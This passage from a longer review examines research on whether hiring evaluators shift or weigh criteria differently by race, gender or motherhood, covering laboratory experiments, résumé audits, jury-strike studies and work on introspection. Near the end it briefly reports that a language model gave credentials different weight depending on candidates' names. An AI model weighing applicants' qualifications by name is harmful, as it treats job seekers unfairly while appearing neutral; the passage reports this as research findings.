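This explanation also makes the theory harder to test, because evaluators can find something ambiguous about almost any candidate. Dovidio and Gaertner acknowledge that other theories could predict bias against clearly strong or clearly weak candidates. Evaluators could, for instance, use poor qualifications as a respectable reason to judge a Black candidate especially harshly. They suggest that sympathy, caution about appearing biased, and the lack of real consequences may have prevented this in their experiment. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A stricter test would measure how ambiguous people find each application before anyone learns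 the applicant's race.

### Conflicting grades and test scores

Gordon Hodson, with Dovidio and Gaertner, examined the criteria more directly in a 2002 study. White students evaluated Black and white college applicants, some of whom had good school grades but poor test scores, or the reverse. An admissions officer can reasonably defend either as the better guide, so the students had a real choice about which mattered more.

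As in the hiring experiment, the students didn't discriminate when an applicant's credentials were all strong or all weak. When grades and test scores conflicted, students who scored relatively high on a prejudice questionnaire favored white applicants. They also ranked the importance of grades and test scores in a way that justified their decisions. This is the closest parallel to the police chief experiment in research on race, because the researchers measured how students ranked the criteria as well as what they decided.

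The role of prejudice scores fits poorly with the theory of aversive racism, which mainly concerns people who consider themselves unprejudiced. In the peer counselor experiment, too, students with higher prejudice scores recommended Black candidates less strongly, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). A simpler explanation is that some of these students held ordinary prejudices and needed an acceptable reason to act on them.

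Dovidio and colleagues reply that even the students who scored high on prejudice in their samples are less prejudiced than the general population, and that about 90% of their participants say they aren't racially prejudiced. They propose that relatively prejudiced people accept nonracial justifications more readily, while the least prejudiced discriminate more indirectly, for example by favoring white people rather than penalizing Black people. In the emergency experiment, high and low scorers behaved similarly. The theory is consistent with both results, but it doesn't specify precisely when prejudice scores should matter.

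### Women who are competent but not likable enough

Evaluators judging women may also shift the criteria toward a quality they think the candidate lacks. In 2008, Julie Phelan, Corinne Moss-Racusin and Laurie Rudman compared how evaluators judged men and women who presented themselves in different ways. Competence ratings predicted hiring judgments better than social skills ratings for most applicants, but social skills mattered more for women who came across as confident and ambitious. Evaluators considered these women highly competent but deficient in social skills, so this emphasis worked against them.

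Psychologists call this *backlash*, a penalty for violating expectations about how women should behave. In *Men Should Be Competent, Women Should Have It All*, Moscatelli, Menegatti and colleagues (2020) connect it to the broader idea that employers judge men mainly on competence but expect women to be competent, sociable and moral. By morality they mean qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness.

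#### What recruiters wrote about 68 candidates

Moscatelli and colleagues first examined reports on 68 people who had applied to an Italian bank in 2010 for a customer service job that included managing credit. Three recruiters from an outside firm had interviewed and tested the candidates, then written a joint report on each. The bank hired 18 of the 39 women (about 46%) and 13 of the 29 men (about 45%).

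Men and women had almost the same chance of getting the job, but the recruiters justified their decisions differently for each in their reports. Two people coded the positive and negative words about competence, sociability and morality. Praise for successful men and criticism of rejected men were both mainly about competence, while successful women received about as much praise for sociability as for competence. Moscatelli and colleagues write that the recruiters rejected women mainly for weaknesses in morality and sociability, but in their counts, criticism of women was spread about evenly across all three qualities.

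These reports come from real hiring decisions, an advantage over the student experiments. But the men and women weren't matched, so the recruiters may have been describing real differences between them. All the reports came from one recruitment process, and the coders knew each candidate's gender because Italian grammar reveals it. The reports also record only the reasons recruiters stated. Similar hiring rates don't show whether men and women with the same qualifications were treated the same.

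#### Higher standards or different weights?

In the second study, 259 students rated how important nine traits would be in choosing a student for their department's teaching board. The students read that the vacancy was either for a woman or for a man, but they saw no actual candidate. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated all three kinds of trait as more important for a woman:

| Quality | Importance for a woman | Importance for a man | Difference |
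|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.33 | 6.04 | +0.29 |
| Morality | 6.04 | 5.29 | +0.75 |
| Sociability | 4.86 | 4.43 | +0.43 |

The gap between the ratings for women and men is largest for morality, but the relative weights hardly differ. As shares of 100%, competence gets about 37% for a woman and 38% for a man, morality 35% and 34%, and sociability 28% for both. This conversion is rough, because a rating of 6 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much weight as a rating of 3. Still, the students seem to have demanded more of women in general rather than shifted weight from one criterion to another. Their scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes didn't predict these ratings.

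#### Does a woman's weak point count most?

In the third study, 123 students each evaluated two specific candidates for a tutoring job, either both men or both women. One candidate had supervisor scores of 8 or 9 out of 10 for competence and 6 or 7 for morality, while the other had the reverse. The students rated how competently and morally each candidate would behave in the job, then how likely they were to select each one.

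The students expected women to be less competent and less moral than men with identical scores, but they didn't select women less often overall. Male students favored women, as men did in the 2020 police chief study, while female students favored men. Moscatelli and colleagues then used a statistical model to see which expectations predicted the selection ratings. For men, only expected competence did. For women, it was either expected competence or expected morality, whichever quality the supervisor had scored lower.

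This looks like the police chief effect in reverse, with evaluators emphasizing whatever a woman lacks, but all the evidence of a gender difference comes from the more competent candidates. Among candidates who were stronger on morality, competence predicted selection for men as well as women. Among the more competent candidates, expected competence mattered significantly less for women than for men, but morality did not matter significantly more for women.

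Both this study and Phelan's estimated weights from ratings, which has another limitation. If almost everyone agrees that a woman is competent, ratings of her competence will hardly vary, so they can't predict who would hire her. A trait that people disagree about may then look more important even if everyone gives both traits the same weight. Phelan's study provides a partial check, because evaluators also saw assertive men as competent, yet competence still mattered most in judging them. Asking participants directly how important each trait was would be a better check.

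In a fourth study by Moscatelli and colleagues, 108 students decided whether to renew a tutor's contract. This time the candidates had already done the job, and the gap between their strong and weak scores was wider. Decisions about women again depended on whichever quality they seemed weaker in.

### Criteria that move and criteria that stay put

When evaluators consistently apply different criteria to two groups, the group that faces extra demands can sometimes benefit. If evaluators always gave honesty more weight for women, an exceptionally honest woman would gain more from her honesty than an equally honest man. If they instead emphasized whatever each woman lacked, neither honesty nor competence would help her as much as it should. Researchers can tell these two patterns apart by swapping the candidates' strengths, as in the police chief experiment.

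By this test, the studies by Norton and colleagues and by Hodson and colleagues are evidence that people change their criteria to fit an individual. The third study by Moscatelli and colleagues is weaker evidence of this for women. Their survey about the teaching board shows an existing difference in the criteria for men and women as groups, since the students had no candidate to fit the criteria to. The bank reports also show a difference between the groups, but in the reasons recruiters gave, which may not match the weights they used.

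Phelan and colleagues' result falls between the two. Evaluators didn't emphasize social skills for every woman, so this wasn't a standing rule for women in general. But the assertive women all seemed competent and less sociable. Researchers would also need to test assertive women who seemed sociable but less competent to find out whether evaluators were shifting the criteria against them. The peer counselor experiment doesn't show whether evaluators shift criteria by race, because the students never said what the job required.

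## What do field studies of real employers add?

Field studies show that employers making real decisions have treated applicants differently by race and by motherhood. Audits that vary the quality of the résumé as well as the name also show whether a better résumé helps one group more than another. Such a difference is indirect evidence that employers weigh the same criteria differently for different groups, but that is only one of several possible explanations.

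### How much does a better résumé help?

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. The stronger résumés showed no more education, but they had nearly a year more experience on average, fewer employment gaps, and extras such as honors or a certificate.

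Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan then compared stronger and weaker résumés, first sorting them by their own judgment of quality. For a second comparison, they used a third of the résumés to estimate which features attracted callbacks and ranked the rest by those features.

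| How they ranked résumés | Name | Callbacks, weaker résumés | Callbacks, stronger résumés | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | White | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 |
| Own judgment | Black | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 |
| Estimated from features | White | 7.18% | 13.60% | 6.42 |
| Estimated from features | Black | 5.37% | 8.60% | 3.23 |

A better résumé helped white applicants more. An extra year of experience raised a white applicant's chance of a callback by about 0.7 percentage points, while the estimate for Black applicants was smaller and not statistically significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers either paid less attention to Black applicants' credentials or discounted them. Employers who preferred white applicants could also produce this pattern by constructing their criteria to give experience more weight when a white applicant had it.

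The study is strong evidence that employers discriminated by race, but only suggestive evidence that they weighed credentials differently for each group. The researchers tested whether each group's gain differed from zero, but not whether the two gains differed from each other. The difference between the gains is 1.78 points in the first ranking and 3.19 in the second, with standard errors of about 1.6 and 2.0. If employers rewarded both groups equally, chance would produce differences at least this large about 25% and 10% of the time.

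### Could employers have used the same criteria for everyone?

Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest, as a simple explanation for their results, that employers who receive hundreds of résumés may stop reading when they see a Black name. A recruiter who never reads an applicant's credentials can't give the applicant credit for them.

Not every employer can have done this, because résumé quality clearly made a difference to Black applicants in the second ranking. But suppose a third of employers ignored Black applicants and the rest treated everyone alike. Black applicants would then get two-thirds as many callbacks as white applicants at each level of quality. In the second ranking, the predicted callback rates for Black applicants would be 4.8% for weaker résumés and 9.1% for stronger ones, close to the actual 5.4% and 8.6%. In the first, they would be 5.7% and 7.2%, compared with the actual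 6.2% and 6.7%. All four predictions are within one standard error of the results, so the data are consistent with no employer having changed the weights for anyone.

A fixed penalty can also make the same résumé improvement raise callback rates by different amounts for Black and white applicants. Suppose employers score each résumé and subtract two points for a Black name, and that 6% of them would call back an applicant with a final score of 5, 7% with a 6, 9% with a 7, and 13% with an 8. A one-point improvement takes a white applicant from 7 to 8 and raises the callback rate by four percentage points. The same improvement takes a Black applicant with an equally good résumé from 5 to 6 and raises the rate by only one percentage point, although employers gave it the same weight for both.

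Employers may instead have trusted the same credentials less when a Black applicant listed them. They would then have given the credentials less weight because of a belief about the evidence, rather than a wish to justify a choice. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt this explanation, since employers could easily verify many of the credentials, such as a certificate in a particular program. They also considered whether employers expected strong Black candidates to have better offers elsewhere, but the racial gap was not smaller for better jobs, as it should have been in that case.

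The names may also have suggested social class as well as race. To check, the researchers looked up how many mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. Within each race and gender, names associated with less educated mothers did not get fewer callbacks.

#### Did written requirements help?

Job advertisements offer another indirect test, because employers who discriminate by adjusting their criteria should find it harder to do so once they have published requirements. About 80% of the advertisements in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study listed at least one requirement. They found no clear relationship between requirements and the racial gap. They estimated that the gap was 2.3 percentage points smaller when an advertisement listed any requirement, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could be large or zero.

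The stated requirements were also too vague to serve as fixed criteria. Half of the advertisements that required experience specified only "some experience," and only 11% of all advertisements specified a level of education. Almost any applicant could meet a requirement for "some experience," and the employer could still decide later how much that experience mattered. Employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" didn't treat Black applicants any better than other employers did.

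### Stricter standards for mothers

*Getting a Job* (Correll, Benard and Paik, 2007) combined a laboratory experiment, which could record hiring standards, with an audit of real employers. In the laboratory, 188 undergraduates evaluated two equally qualified applicants for a marketing job. The applicants had the same gender and race, but only one was a parent. The students believed that the applicants were real and that their opinions would influence the hiring decision.

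The students said how well each applicant would have to do on a management exam to be considered, and how many days a month the applicant could arrive late or leave early before they would no longer recommend hiring:

| | Mothers | Childless women | Fathers | Childless men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam percentile required | 72.4 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Late or short days allowed | 3.16 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
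| Recommended for hire | 47% | 84% | 73% | 62% |

The students required a higher exam score from mothers than from anyone else. But they were as strict about lateness with childless men as with mothers, and more lenient with childless women and fathers.

These are differences in the minimum a candidate must reach, so they are evidence of a double standard rather than constructed criteria. The students didn't say how much punctuality should count compared with, say, sales experience. They also rated mothers as less competent and less committed to work than equally qualified childless women. When Correll and colleagues adjusted for those two ratings, the penalties for mothers in hiring, pay, promotion and management training shrank by 31% to 46%. Stereotyped judgments of ability therefore seem to explain part of the bias, but the rest could have several causes, including a belief that mothers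 ought to be at home.

For the audit, the researchers applied for marketing and business jobs with 638 employers in a large northeastern city. Each employer received similar résumés from two women or two men, one of whom was a parent. The parent was an officer of a parent-teacher association and mentioned moving to the city with a "family," while the other applicant was an officer of a college alumni association.

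Employers called back 6.6% of the childless women and 3.1% of the mothers. The difference was statistically significant, but if about half the employers received the women's applications, it rests on roughly 21 callbacks against 10, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Fathers did no worse than childless men, even though the men's applications differed in the same way as the women's, so it is unlikely that employers simply preferred people who volunteer for an alumni association.

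The two studies agree closely on outcomes. Childless women did 1.8 times as well as mothers when students judged them and 2.1 times as well when employers did. Leslie, King and colleagues (2008), in *Triangulation Across Methodologies*, cite this kind of agreement to defend laboratory research against the criticism that it reveals little about real organizations. But they acknowledge that field evidence linking stereotypes to discrimination is rare, because employers don't normally record their stereotypes. Field evidence linking standards to discrimination is rare for the same reason. The students stated their standards and the employers made callbacks, but neither group did both, and Correll and colleagues accept that their audit can't identify the mechanism.

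### What employers said and what they did

In a 2005 study, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian collected both statements and decisions from the same employers. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* (2005) describes how pairs of male college students, both white or both Black, posed as applicants for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee. One member of each pair had an invented conviction for a drug felony. Several months later, the researchers telephoned the employers and asked how likely they would be to hire a similar ex-offender.

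More than 60% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire the applicant, whether the researchers described him as white or Black. In the audit, employers had called back only 17% of white applicants with a conviction and 5% of Black applicants with one. Employers' stated willingness to hire therefore didn't differ by race, although their callbacks had shown a large racial gap.

Part of the difference between 60% and these callback rates arises because employers in the survey considered one applicant in isolation, while each ex-offender in the audit competed with at least one similar applicant who had no record. An employer can sincerely be willing to hire someone with a conviction and still prefer a similar applicant without one. But that preference doesn't explain the racial gap, because white and Black ex-offenders both faced such competition.

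Pager and Quillian also found almost no relationship between what an individual employer said and what that employer did. Other researchers often cite this as evidence that surveys can't predict behavior. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?*, show that the study had too little data to support that conclusion. Only 156 employers had usable results from both stages, and together they had called back 11 applicants with a conviction. A study of this size would have had a 22% to 66% chance of detecting even a strong relationship, depending on how the survey answers were grouped.

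In the original grouping, which combined "somewhat likely" with "very likely," about 7% of both willing and unwilling employers had called the ex-offender back. When Brauer and colleagues grouped the answers differently, they estimated a 76% to 81% probability that the more willing employers were also more likely to call. The survey clearly overstated employers' willingness overall, but it may still help identify which employers are more open than others.

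#### Did a conviction count for more against Black applicants?

Among applicants without a conviction in Pager's original audit, 34% of white men and 14% of Black men received a callback. White men with a conviction received callbacks slightly more often than Black men without one.

A conviction reduced callbacks by 17 percentage points for white applicants and 9 for Black applicants. It removed half of white applicants' callbacks and nearly two-thirds of Black applicants'. The conviction therefore appears to have hurt white men more in percentage points, but Black men more as a proportion. Percentage points may mislead because Black applicants had fewer callbacks to lose, and proportions can mislead if employers subtract a fixed penalty for a conviction and call back applicants who score above a cutoff. Callbacks alone don't show how heavily employers weighed the conviction for each race.

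### Which gaps have closed?

*On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best long-term evidence on gender. This preregistered analysis combined 85 audits from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 applications. In mixed jobs and jobs associated with men, the earlier bias against women was gone from 2009 onward and may have reversed slightly. In jobs associated with women, bias against men stayed about the same. When Schaerer and colleagues asked scientists and members of the public to predict the trend, both groups expected bias against women to decline but overestimated how much would remain.

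These findings make the 2020 police chief replication less surprising, since audits of real employers had also stopped finding an overall preference for men. Fear of looking sexist in an experiment can't explain the change in the audits. The persistent bias against men in female-typed jobs resembles the result of the women's studies experiment, in which students shifted the criteria to favor the woman. But the callbacks don't show whether employers shifted their criteria against those men.

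An average gender gap of zero can also hide bias against some women. In the audit by Correll and colleagues, childless women were more likely to get a callback than childless men, and much more likely than mothers. An audit whose applicants didn't mention children would have missed the penalty for mothers and might have found a preference for women.

Racial discrimination has been more persistent. In 2017, Quillian, Pager and two colleagues combined 24 US field studies and found no decline since 1989 in discrimination against Black applicants. White applicants received on average about 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. A distinctively Black name made an applicant 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear from an employer.

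The gap varied greatly between companies, and about a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The same economists named and graded 97 of the companies in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). They found little gender difference on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. Researchers looking for constructed criteria in the field might do best to start with the companies that have the largest gaps.

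### Changing reasons in court

A court judging one employer's decision can't rely on averages across thousands of applications, but it can compare what the employer said at different times. Under US employment law, a rejected applicant usually first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the applicant can try to show that this reason is a *pretext*, a false explanation that hides the real one.

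In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an employer's changing explanations were themselves evidence of pretext. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had sued Sears for not hiring Francisco Santana, a Hispanic applicant, and Sears had given different justifications at different times. The appeals court overturned a lower court's ruling for Sears and allowed the case to continue.

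This rule works best against an employer who first says the job needed more education and later says it needed more experience. It is less useful against constructed criteria, because an evaluator may adjust the criteria before giving any reason and then give the same reason every time. Explanations can also change innocently, for example when a company's first reply comes from someone who didn't make the decision. Inconsistent reasons therefore allow a court to infer discrimination, but they don't measure how the employer weighed the candidates.

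### Criteria before and after

No audit appears to have recorded a recruiter's criteria before and after the recruiter learned who the applicant was. Bertrand and Mullainathan had the published requirements and the callbacks, but not how much weight employers gave each criterion. Pager and Quillian questioned employers only after the audit, and asked about their willingness to hire rather than what the job required.

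Such a study would be hard to run. A recruiter asked by a researcher to rate the importance of education and experience would probably realize it was an experiment. Asking might also prevent the behavior the study was meant to detect, since the bias in Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment disappeared when participants committed to their criteria first.

Instead of asking employers about their criteria, researchers could send them two applications with opposite strengths and randomly swap the names, as in the laboratory experiments. But a fixed penalty for Black names could also lead employers to prefer whichever applicant was white, so researchers would still need some record of what recruiters thought the job required.

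## Do evaluators know what drove their choice?

Even a full record of what recruiters said a job required wouldn't show whether they believed it. Experiments suggest that people who give a respectable reason for a biased choice often believe that reason, though some are lying. But the clearest evidence comes from settings other than hiring, and it rarely shows whether people are deceiving themselves or don't know what influenced them.

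Suppose an evaluator hires a man over a woman and says the job needs education, but would still have hired the man, citing his experience, if the two had swapped credentials. The evaluator may know that gender drove the choice and be lying because it would be illegal or embarrassing to say so.

Or the evaluator may be self-deceived. Wanting to hire A makes arguments for education come to mind more easily and seem more convincing, and the evaluator doesn't notice this effect.

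Evaluators may also be unable to observe that gender affected their judgment, whether or not they wanted to hire a man. If so, when someone asks for a reason, they offer a plausible theory, much as an outsider would.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A liar should become more candid when honesty is safe or accuracy is rewarded. Self-deception depends on wanting something to be true, so the bias should grow with the desire to hire A, and promising anonymity shouldn't make the evaluator confess. Evaluators who can't tell what caused their choice should also be wrong about influences that nobody would want to hide, and their explanations should be no more accurate than a stranger's guesses. More than one explanation can apply to the same person. For example, someone might not realize that gender mattered but be willing to lie about it if they found out.

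### Evaluators who felt objective

In the police chief experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen also measured how objective the students considered their own judgment. Students who rated themselves as objective set criteria that favored the man (beta = .43) and gave him higher hiring ratings (beta = .53). A beta is a standardized measure of how strongly two things are related, and values around .5 are large for social psychology. Students who didn't consider themselves objective showed neither bias, and scores on a measure of sexism didn't predict either one.

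This looks like self-deception, because the students who were most confident of their fairness were the most biased. Shifting the criteria could create that confidence, since the preferred candidate then wins by the evaluator's own rules. Or the confidence could come first, if people who trust their objectivity don't question their first impressions. The result also doesn't rule out lying, since a student who knowingly favored the man could have claimed to be objective and hidden any sexist attitudes on the questionnaire.

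The statistical evidence is also weak. The interaction, which tests whether the bias depended on self-rated objectivity, had a p value of .048 in a sample of 73. Even if the true effect were as large as Uhlmann and Cohen observed, an identical experiment would reach significance only about half the time. In the 2020 replication, the participants who saw themselves as highly objective favored women rather than men. Still, neither study gives any reason to think that feeling objective protects against bias.

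### Choosing which juror to strike

American courts regularly ask lawyers to explain a similar choice. Each side in a jury trial can remove some potential jurors with *peremptory challenges*, or strikes, which normally need no explanation. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court prohibited strikes based on race. If a strike seems to be based on race, the lawyer must now give the judge a race-neutral reason for it.

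*Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) tested how much such reasons reveal about what drove a choice. College students, advanced law students and practicing attorneys played the prosecutor in a case against a Black defendant charged with robbery and aggravated assault. The prosecution relied heavily on DNA evidence. Participants had to use their last strike on one of two potential jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other knew little about science and was skeptical of statistics. One juror was Black and the other white, and the researchers varied which was which.

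Morrison, in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, a law article, gives the strike rates:

| Juror | Struck when Black | Struck when white |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 77% | 53% |
| Skeptic about statistics | 47% | 23% |

Being Black raised either juror's chance of removal by 24 percentage points. Yet 96% of participants said their most important reason was either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the other juror's skepticism about statistics.

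These figures imply that, apart from chance, race decided the strike for at least 24 in every 100 participants. At most 4 in 100 could have named race as their main reason, so at least 20 in 100 made a choice that depended on race but gave a different main reason.

Their reasons may have been true. Averaged across both versions, participants struck the journalist 65% of the time, so the writing about police misconduct probably counted against that juror. Someone who struck the Black journalist may have done so because of both the writing and the juror's race, but mentioned only the writing. As in the construction job study, the reasons participants gave would have changed with their choices even if nobody had changed their criteria.

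#### Unaware or unwilling to admit it?

In *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology*, Sommers argues that people are often unaware that race influenced them, as well as unwilling to admit it to themselves or others. The experiment can't distinguish unawareness from unwillingness. Participants could have consciously used race strategically, because many lawyers believe that Black jurors are less likely to convict a Black defendant, and they would have had a strong social reason not to mention it.

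Some real lawyers do lie about their reasons. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who admitted that "pretext is the name of the game here." She also describes David Baldus's study of 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia, in which prosecutors overwhelmingly struck Black jurors and defense lawyers overwhelmingly struck white ones. Baldus concluded that both sides saw this as a rational and necessary way to protect their clients.

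*Batson's Blind Spot*, an analysis of real jury selection, found the largest racial gaps in strikes among jurors who knew the defendant or had a friend or relative accused of a crime. Prosecutors have an obvious race-neutral reason to strike these jurors, and they seem to have acted on it more readily when the juror was Black. This fits the laboratory finding that discrimination increases when people have an excuse. But the pattern doesn't show whether prosecutors were lying to the judge or deceiving themselves, because they would need an excuse either way.

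Some states have stopped relying on the distinction. Washington in 2018 and California in 2020 replaced the requirement to find purposeful discrimination with a test based on how a peremptory strike of a juror would look to an objective observer. Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022.

### Explanations that a stranger could give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known argument that people lack access to the causes of their judgments. They propose that when people explain a judgment, they usually work out what could plausibly have caused it, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than consulting a memory of how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of their enemies were there.

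In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, passersby examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Self-deception is an unlikely explanation because they had no obvious motive to favor the right-hand pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept, however, that some may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish.

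Nisbett (2006), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a later essay with the same title, applied the argument to hiring by asking readers whether they really knew why they had chosen their latest employee over the runner-up. One of the experiments in the 1977 article, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, was in fact about a job applicant. Women read a long application from a woman who wanted to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers independently varied five details:

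- whether the application described her as attractive
- whether it gave her an excellent academic record
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the participant expected to meet her.

Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would influence their own ratings. Nisbett and Bellows correlated the participants' reports with the details' real effects and with the outsiders' guesses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

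| Judgment | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were also accurate, correlating .98 with the real effects. For the other judgments, participants' reports had little relationship to the real effects but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories about what affects such judgments, and that these theories happened to be right about intelligence.

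Earlier studies had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave each piece of information, then estimated the actual weights from their decisions. The reported and actual weights differed seriously, but in almost every study they corresponded at least a little. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this partial accuracy to training, because a stockbroker can recite the rules for valuing a stock before seeing any stocks. They expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate for the same reason. If this explanation is right, evaluators should report their weights least accurately when a job has no agreed rules, which is also when they have the most freedom to shift the criteria.

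#### How well does the argument hold up?

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their studies used inappropriate statistical tests. The critics reanalyzed the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

The correlations are also imprecise. If each compares five details, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91. The experiment therefore can't establish that participants had no insight into their judgments of sympathy.

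Agreement with outsiders is also weak evidence that people are only guessing at their own reasons. A stranger can guess why a driver brakes at a red light, but the driver may still know why. Nisbett and Wilson propose that reports should count as evidence of awareness only if they are more accurate than outsiders' predictions. By this standard, the participants couldn't have shown much awareness of how they judged intelligence, because the outsiders' predictions were already almost perfectly accurate.

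Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though the researchers themselves were often mistaken about which details would matter. Participants may also have been right that something else influenced them more than the detail under test. Because the researchers asked for explanations only after the judgment, the studies don't show that people could never observe their own thinking as it happened.

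The argument is also harder to apply to discrimination, because almost everyone has heard that race and gender affect hiring, while most people would never suspect that a stocking's position affects its appeal. If evaluators were only consulting a shared theory of why people choose as they do, some should mention race or gender. Their silence suggests that they are reluctant to apply the theory to themselves, or to admit that it applies. Researchers could test this by showing outsiders the same candidates and the evaluator's choice, then asking what decided it. If the outsiders mentioned race much more often than the evaluators did, the evaluators' lack of access to their own mental processes couldn't be the whole explanation.

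### Defending a choice one didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew that some of the participants' explanations were wrong. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

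Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those they identified in an interview afterward raises the total to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. When Johansson and colleagues described the swaps as a hypothetical experiment, 84% of those who had missed every swap were confident they would have noticed.

The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Some participants justified their supposed choice with features that only the rejected face had, so these couldn't have been the reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, even though they were holding the photograph of the other one. Independent raters found that explanations after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

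Lying is an unlikely explanation. Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet out of politeness, but the interviewers gave them several chances to mention it, and finally let those who reported noticing something pick out the photographs they suspected. Participants also had no stake in which face they chose. In a later experiment, the same laboratory secretly switched products that people had tasted or smelled, and participants noticed no more than a third of the switches.

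This is strong evidence that a sincere, fluent explanation can be made up. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because the participants were wrong about what they had chosen, and employers normally know whom they hired. A hiring committee that argued about the candidates for an hour may also remember more about its decision than someone who chose quickly between two faces. Evaluators could still invent a reason for a choice they remember well, but the card trick doesn't show how often this happens.

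### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and usually give up the conclusion if they can't. Their wish influences which facts and rules come to mind. Because each of these may be sound, people experience what Kunda and others call an "illusion of objectivity." They don't realize that a different wish would have led them to different facts, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

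An evaluator who prefers A and remembers several educated employees who did well has the facts right, but hasn't tried as hard to remember experienced employees who also did well. Selective memory wouldn't produce a respectable case for A if B were better in every respect, so Kunda's account helps explain why bias so often appears when candidates have mixed credentials.

Research on accuracy also suggests that bias can begin before anyone asks for a reason. Kunda describes experiments in which people relied less on first impressions if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them afterward did not have this effect. If the same is true of hiring, an evaluator explaining a decision may be sincerely defending an impression that was biased from the start.

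Kunda acknowledges an old objection to this kind of research, that people may reach a convenient conclusion because their existing beliefs make it seem more plausible, rather than because they want it to be true. This also applies to the police chief experiment, and the day care experiment that Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed supports the objection.

### Which explanation fits hiring best?

The hiring experiments give little support to the idea that evaluators who shift criteria are mostly lying. Students in a laboratory aren't filling a job and can't be sued over their choice, and those in the police chief experiment stated their criteria before they had any decision to excuse. The simpler explanation is that they sincerely believed in their criteria, whatever caused that belief. But people may lie to look good even when nothing else is at stake, and if men in the 2020 replication favored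 the woman because they guessed the purpose of the study, some of them were consciously trying to look good.

Self-deception and lack of introspective access are harder to separate, because researchers seldom measure whom evaluators want to hire before asking what the job requires. Hodson's finding that more prejudiced students ranked grades and test scores in the order that favored white applicants is some evidence of a motive. But those students may also have expected white applicants to do better at college, and a mistaken expectation can affect judgment even when the evaluator has no wish to favor anyone.

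The evidence from real employers can't rule out any of these explanations. The Milwaukee employers' survey answers showed none of the racial gap in their callbacks. They may have hidden a preference from the researcher on the telephone, convinced themselves that they had none, or never noticed that race affected their decisions.

A better experiment would first measure which candidate each evaluator hoped to hire, then pay them to report accurately how much each credential had influenced them across many applications. If payment made their reports more accurate, some had probably been withholding what they knew. If it didn't, but the errors consistently favored the candidate they had hoped for, self-deception would be more likely. Researchers still couldn't check whether a particular reason had produced a particular decision. They can try to check this in a language model by editing its written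 reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

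## Do language models weigh the same qualification differently for different people?

In the most detailed study so far, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some credentials slightly more or less weight depending on the candidate's name, even though its average scores hardly differed between groups. Other researchers have found that some models favor women or Black applicants overall, but an overall preference doesn't show how a model weighs credentials. No published study appears to have tested whether models shift their criteria to suit a preferred candidate.

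### Estimating a model's weights

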